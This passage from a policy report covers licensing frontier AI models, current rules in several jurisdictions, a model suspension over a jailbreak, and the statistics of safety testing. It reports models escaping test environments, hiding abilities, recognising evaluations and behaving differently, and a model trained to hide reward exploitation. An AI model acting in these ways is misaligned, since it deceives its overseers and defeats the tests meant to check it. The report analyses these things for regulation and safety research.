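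Thresholds also go out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that a model from late 2023 with seven billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. To address this, Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency write requirements for each model, much as the FAA writes special conditions for an unusual aircraft.

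But flexible rules give officials more room to be arbitrary. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* gives the dates as 12 June to 1 July. According to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. The case supports opponents who fear giving officials this discretion. It also shows that a government can halt a model without any licensing law. A published standard would at least have given Anthropic a rule to cite in its defence.

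Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. Anderljung and colleagues concede this and warn that a regulator with too little expertise may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it oversees. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former officials can work for companies they regulated. These measures would help, but Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when there are only a few firms to watch. If so, a regulator would have a reason to favor the market concentration that opponents fear.

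Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare start-ups the cost of compliance, though a small company might still build something dangerous. The thresholds wouldn't stop large companies from shaping the rules. Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state AI bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Such laws add little to what the companies would do anyway, but they don't prove regulatory capture, since sensible practice is a reasonable place to start.

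### The First Amendment

American opponents also have an argument based on the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that people must get permission before they publish. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and it counted posting the code online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing, so the decision is not a binding precedent.

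A government that wanted to license model weights could answer that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but let the government restrict what the code did. The Supreme Court has not decided how this reasoning applies to model weights.

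Even if model weights are speech, some forms of licensing might be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. Anthropic's draft bill is fairly close to this, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. A law that let an agency leave an application undecided for a year would be harder to defend.

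Courts have occasionally allowed prior restraint when the danger seemed extreme. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

The legal risk is probably greatest for open-weight models, where approval before release matters most. A hosted model resembles an ordinary commercial service, many of which governments license. Publishing weights is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. A licence for the training run might be easier to defend, since it would regulate the use of a data centre before there was anything to publish.

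### Safety bodies run by industry

Some opponents of licensing would rather let companies regulate themselves, and the best-known example is in the nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer has used the grades in setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO.

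INPO also needed the NRC's help. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then helped push out the utility's senior managers. Neither body noticed in time that acid was eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found a large cavity in 2002.

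In aviation, the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. It studies accidents and flight data and persuades its members to adopt improvements voluntarily. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% in the decade to 2008, and gives the team part of the credit. Pilots can also report their own mistakes through a confidential programme run by NASA, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. But these schemes operated alongside pilot licensing and aircraft certification, so the results support adding such schemes to an approval system, but they are little evidence of what would happen without one.

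AI companies have less reason to cooperate than the utilities did. Most utilities in the 1980s did not compete for customers, and they knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete fiercely, and agreements between them may break antitrust law. Anthropic wants legal protection for companies that share information about threats. Companies could start sharing information about incidents confidentially well before a licensing regime, and this would be useful whether or not one followed. Sharing would have little effect on developers that chose not to join.

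### Where the gate should stand

Approval just before release comes too late to prevent theft of the weights or harm from internal use. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators rarely face this problem, because a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will take and use it. Business Today reports that models under test have also escaped their closed environments and probed outside networks.

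A law can fail to cover these dangers because of how it defines its terms. The text of the FRONTIER Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A rule that applied only to deployment in this sense would not cover a company's use of its own model.

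Other fields already require approval at an earlier stage. Anderljung and colleagues point to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before it may fly, and to the American programme for dangerous pathogens, under which laboratories must register, assess security risks and accept inspections. Nuclear licensing also begins before the applicant receives any material.

A regulator deciding whether to license a model before training has little evidence, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Developers can forecast general performance fairly well, but a particular skill sometimes appears unexpectedly. A licence at this stage is therefore best suited to things the regulator can already check, such as how the company will protect the weights and who will have access to them. It could also require the company to pause if the model did much better in tests during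 training than forecast. A full safety review before training would mostly be guesswork, and Anderljung and colleagues worry that heavy rules on development would slow safety research.

*Certified Safe* accepts that a government might start with approval before release and add approval before training later, once models are more attractive to thieves. There is a good case for the reverse order, because checking a company's security takes less scientific knowledge than judging a finished model, and the recent escapes happened during testing. Open-weight models could need a further approval after hosted access begins and before the weights are published, because until publication the developer can still fix a fault or withdraw the model.

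## What governments require of AI models before release

The United States, the European Union, China and South Korea all have rules or programmes for the most capable AI models, but none of them requires a separate approval before a developer publishes the weights. As of December 2026, China comes closest to requiring approval before release, because a company needs clearance from the internet regulator before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. The EU and South Korea make developers assess the risks of their largest models and report to officials, and California makes them publish safety plans. The US federal government only invites developers to submit models for testing, although it used export controls to halt Fable 5.

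### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that set up the testing programme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

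The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. Testing is therefore voluntary and has no pass mark. The benchmark determines which models the government wants to examine, and a developer may release a model whatever the examination finds. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

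Lawyers at Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on a federal standard. They also expect that companies could come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme if it has many participants. Foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

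Officials had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and described it to AI companies at a closed meeting the next day. The White House did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people who spoke to reporters. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) was among the first reports that the framework left out open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American reports that it covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capability (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). Companies and officials may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. A breakthrough open-weight model might also have to undergo review later.

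The exemption extends to Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The administration gave no formal reason for the exemption. But Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference that week that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of approval. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and others in the industry think open models improve security and had lobbied against restricting them.

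The exemption for open-weight models also has a practical justification. The government needs a developer's cooperation to study a closed model, whereas it can download an open-weight model once it is published. A Chinese company would be unlikely to submit an open-weight model to the NSA even without the exemption. But testing after publication comes too late to change the release, so the exemption removes early testing from the models that would benefit most from it. Amodei wants mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models.

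Five Democratic senators objected to the wider process in a letter of 3 August, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and thought it would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off. Their main example was the suspension of Anthropic's models, but they also noted that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. They asked for a framework set by statute.

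### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and offered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. American export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology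 to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the jailbreak to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

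Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It said the technique worked only for a narrow set of tasks, and that thousands of hours of testing before release, some of it by the US government and UK AISI, had found no jailbreak that unlocked hacking abilities broadly. When the company then gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the code for the exploit.

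If those results are right, attackers could get elsewhere nearly everything the suspension kept from them. But the results are Anthropic's own, and the government did not publish its evidence. Officials also had some reason to be cautious, because only safeguards keep Fable's public users from using the abilities of Mythos. A small gap in those safeguards could be the first sign of a larger one, and three days after release nobody could rule that out.

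On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought both were extremely strong.

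The company promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique.

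*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Trump's government used another power to stop a release ten days after ruling out licensing under his order. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After this case, developers may treat the government's informal requests more like orders.

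The directive worked because Fable was a closed model. US export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so they would probably not have applied if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June.

### State laws

California has the main binding American law on frontier models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing those assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

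Besides these disclosure duties, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, which gives the state some view of dangers before release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. California does not require a developer to wait for a reply or meet a set safety standard, but a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty.

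Open-weight developers have the same duties as other developers under SB 53, because the law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. Those that earn $500 million a year or less have only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped the ban when they amended the law to resemble California's. The ban would have set a safety threshold, but no one would have been responsible for approving models against it.

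*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A House bill would move the subject of all three laws to the federal level. The June 2026 House draft drew on the state laws and used the same $500 million figure, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill that comes closest to requiring full approval before release. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme. A developer that deployed a model without clearance would owe $1 million a day. A company earning billions might pay that fine for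 a few weeks if a rival was about to release a competing model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has drawn more support. Developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers themselves would not need a licence. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend any development, deployment or internal use that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

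Trahan was rewriting the bill by November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that were less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and require audits and disclosure where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

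Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Other bills would require companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, or would ban superintelligence.

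Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Trump has suggested that existing powers are sufficient. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans support tighter rules. In early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. A law on auditing and incident reports looks possible in 2027, but mandatory approval looks unlikely while Trump is president.

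### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These are mostly disclosure duties, but developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter ones. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

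The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require the developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing the model.

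A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by about the time they release a model, and they may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. An aircraft manufacturer also makes that judgement, but then has to convince the FAA. Meta refused to sign the code, which is voluntary, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and can do so in other ways.

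For the familiar design of neural network, engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

A token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the model uses all of its 405 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

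Llama 3.1: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The Llama model was at almost four times the EU's threshold and the DeepSeek model was at a third of it, although DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most benchmarks. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, but for an open-weight model the decision would probably come after people had downloaded it.

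The AI Act's open-source exemption frees developers from providing technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licence, restrict companies with very many users. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so the AI Act, unlike the US framework, applies its strictest duties to the largest open-weight models.

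People who modify a model may also become responsible for it. The guidelines suggest that this should happen when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing safeguards takes far less, so the rule applies almost exclusively to large companies that substantially retrain a model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The recall power gives it a lawful and public way to do to other closed models what the US government did to Fable. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before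 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret that condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The company assesses its own service, or hires someone to do so, and sends the results, its test questions and its lists of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial and national officials review the file, may test the service, and can ask for changes. A company that builds an application on a model that has already been filed usually needs only a simpler registration.

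This is called a filing, but it works as approval because a company can't lawfully open the service until the authorities accept the file. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out what a provider should check. Although formally only recommended, it gives companies and officials a common set of pass marks.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
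|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The test questions cover 31 risks, including subverting the state, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. The last row of the table is sensible, because without it a company could pass with a model that refuses almost everything. Few other rules anywhere set numerical pass marks for a model's output.

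But the pass marks in China's standard measure how a model behaves on average. A model could give one user in a thousand usable instructions for a weapon and still pass comfortably. The FAA, by contrast, concentrates on failures far too rare to appear in a sample of that size. The standard also has no separate pass mark for help with hacking or with making pathogens. China has the strictest procedure of the four jurisdictions, but it covers somewhat different harms from those that proposals for licensing frontier models usually address.

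Publishing weights alone probably does not trigger the filing, although the measures don't expressly settle the point. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. Anyone who used the weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to file. Leading Chinese developers mostly run such chatbots themselves, so officials see many of their models. But the review covers the service, including its keyword filters and monitoring, and someone who downloads the weights in another country gets neither.

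### South Korea and the thresholds compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The developer of a system trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a way to deal with safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry, but does not need approval before release. Under the implementing decree, these duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses a wide and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Few systems, if any, met all the conditions when the law took effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

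The Llama model in the calculation above is over the European threshold but below those of South Korea and California. Unlike compute, a cyber benchmark measures an ability that could do harm, but it can be run only after the developer has built the model. The American benchmark is also secret. The table is current as of December 2026 and omits US export controls, which had no published threshold in Fable's case.

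| Rule | Trigger | What the developer does | Type of rule | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and framework | High cyber capability on a classified benchmark | May give the government up to 30 days' access | Voluntary testing | Reportedly exempt |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publishes a safety framework and a report on each new model; reports incidents | Disclosure and filing | Covered |
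| New York, RAISE Act (main duties from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California | Disclosure and filing | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notifies the Commission, tests the model, reduces risks, reports incidents | Testing and filing | Covered |
| EU, other general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Documents the model, follows copyright law, summarises the training data | Disclosure | Partly exempt |
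| China, Interim Measures | A public service in China that could influence opinion | Passes content tests and files before launch | Filing that works as approval | Publishing weights alone probably doesn't count |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, advanced technology and serious risk | Assesses and reduces risks; submits the results | Testing and filing | No separate exemption |

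## What evidence can show that a model is safe enough

The EU, California and South Korea make developers assess severe risks, but none specifies how much evidence is enough. The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, which can be convincing for common failures but proves very little about rare ones.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone makes a certain kind of request. The chance that n independent requests produce no dangerous answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean result, testers can reject any value of p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't reject, called the 95% upper bound, is about:

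−ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 3 times in 10,000. If users make a million requests like those tested each day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate, with a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
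| 520 | 1 in 174 | About 5,700 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | About one every three years |

The first row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 520 without a failure only about once in 200 tries, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A model that failed once in 10,000 requests would pass 95% of the time.

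Demonstrating that a design meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same point about flight software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take at least 45,000 years.

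This is why aviation relies on analysis of the design and on duplicate systems. AI developers also use several layers of safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and a model that fails to refuse one in 1,000 would then together miss one in a million, but a cleverly disguised request may well fool both. Butler and Finelli doubted that programs fail independently even when separate teams write them. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

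### Attackers and repeated prompts

The 3/n bound assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will get after release, but an attacker picks the requests most likely to work and keeps trying. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore studies bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a budget of attempts, which is closer to what an approver needs to know.

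The bound doesn't apply if the attacker makes a kind of request the testers never tried. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so the benchmarks may still be close to real attacks. Nobody outside the companies can check, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

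The trials in a test are often not independent either. Testers commonly write a few hundred templates and generate variations on each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If each template has m variations and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of trials shrinks by a factor of roughly:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. The 10,000 clean trials then provide as much evidence as about 2,900 independent trials, and the possible number of failures rises from 300 a day to about 1,000.

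Attacks by skilled people count as even fewer trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. But Kaur shows that one such trial can be stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if the expert usually breaks unsafe models and rarely breaks safe ones. Suppose the expert succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the expert breaks 85% of acceptable models too, the factor is only 1.5. Testers have to try the same attack on models whose weaknesses they already know to learn which case applies, and Kaur finds that almost no developer reports the results of such tests.

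### Tests of abilities and safeguards

A capability test measures whether a model could help with something dangerous. In 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other groups published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got 22.1% right on questions chosen for their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8%. A low score on a test like this is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score is harder to interpret because answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing it.

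If a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that the safeguards keep people from using it. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a version of Claude protected by filters, and 183 of them spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public. Within a week, four people had got past all eight levels of the new challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had changed the filters in between so that they refused fewer harmless requests, but an approver who had relied on the first result would still have been overconfident.

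It is more useful to report how much work an attack takes. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also said that experts needed about ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, but more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later. Seven hours would deter a casual user but not a state, and once an attacker publishes the technique, others can use it without repeating the work.

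### Trials with people

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it measures how much the model helps. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest such trial in biology in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that represent the steps in making a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

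So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Anthropic had found a larger effect in a smaller trial in which people only wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it.

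Uplift trials provide the most direct evidence about misuse, but they take the longest to produce it. By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, developers had released stronger models than the ones it tested. An approver would nearly always have to judge a new model from trials of an older one.

### Audits and safety cases

An alignment audit looks for aims or habits that the developer did not intend. To test whether audits work, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. In results published in March 2025, three of four teams discovered the hidden aim without being told what it was. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests. The exercise shows that auditors can find a planted aim when they know there is something to look for. It is weaker evidence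 that they would find an aim that arose by accident and took a form nobody had thought of.

A safety case puts such results into an argument. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an outline of a safety case for the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer. The argument is that a model can't do serious damage this way if it can't evade monitoring and doesn't understand its own situation well enough to plan. The researchers built five tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring and 11 of its understanding of its situation, and the models they tried did not reach worrying levels of either ability.

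Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge each step. But an argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities fails as soon as the model passes the tests for those capabilities. The developer must then argue that its safeguards would hold against a capable model, which is much harder to show.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review found that the contractors had left 40% of the hazards open and that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer writing a safety case for a model it wants to sell would be under similar pressure to assume the model is safe, so the case is weak evidence unless an independent reviewer tries hard to refute it.

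### When the tests themselves mislead

All this evidence depends on tests bringing out what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or it may underperform deliberately. In an exercise at UK AISI in 2025, one team trained models to hide some of their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell them from weaker models by their answers. Further training on correct answers was better at bringing out the hidden abilities. An approver should therefore be wary of a low score unless the testers made a serious effort to raise it.

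Models can also recognise tests. In 2025, researchers including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. In a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

Models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its reasoning about being tested, its behaviour changed too, so some of the improvement probably came from the model noticing the test. Running more tests of the same kind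 would not fix this, since the model could recognise those as well.

Testers also run out of hard tasks. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not give reliable results above that. This is a lower bound, and anyone deciding whether a model is too capable to release needs an upper bound. Harder tasks are expensive to produce because people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

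### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose turning approval into a statistical test with a definite pass or fail. An authority would first announce the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs the limit covers. Testers would then feed the system small variations on sample inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without seeing the weights. The first step is the best part, because it makes a government state publicly how much risk it is accepting, and anyone can later repeat the test and challenge the certificate.

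The second step can't support the limits they have in mind. Their example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, though they have not certified a real system. The method fits a bell curve to the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer to estimate how often the network would choose that answer. In one experiment with typing errors, it estimated that a network would be right 94.44% of the time, when the true figure was 94.61%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

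The method then combines results from different inputs with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For 99% confidence and a margin of error t, the formula requires this many inputs:

n ≥ ln(100) ÷ 2t²

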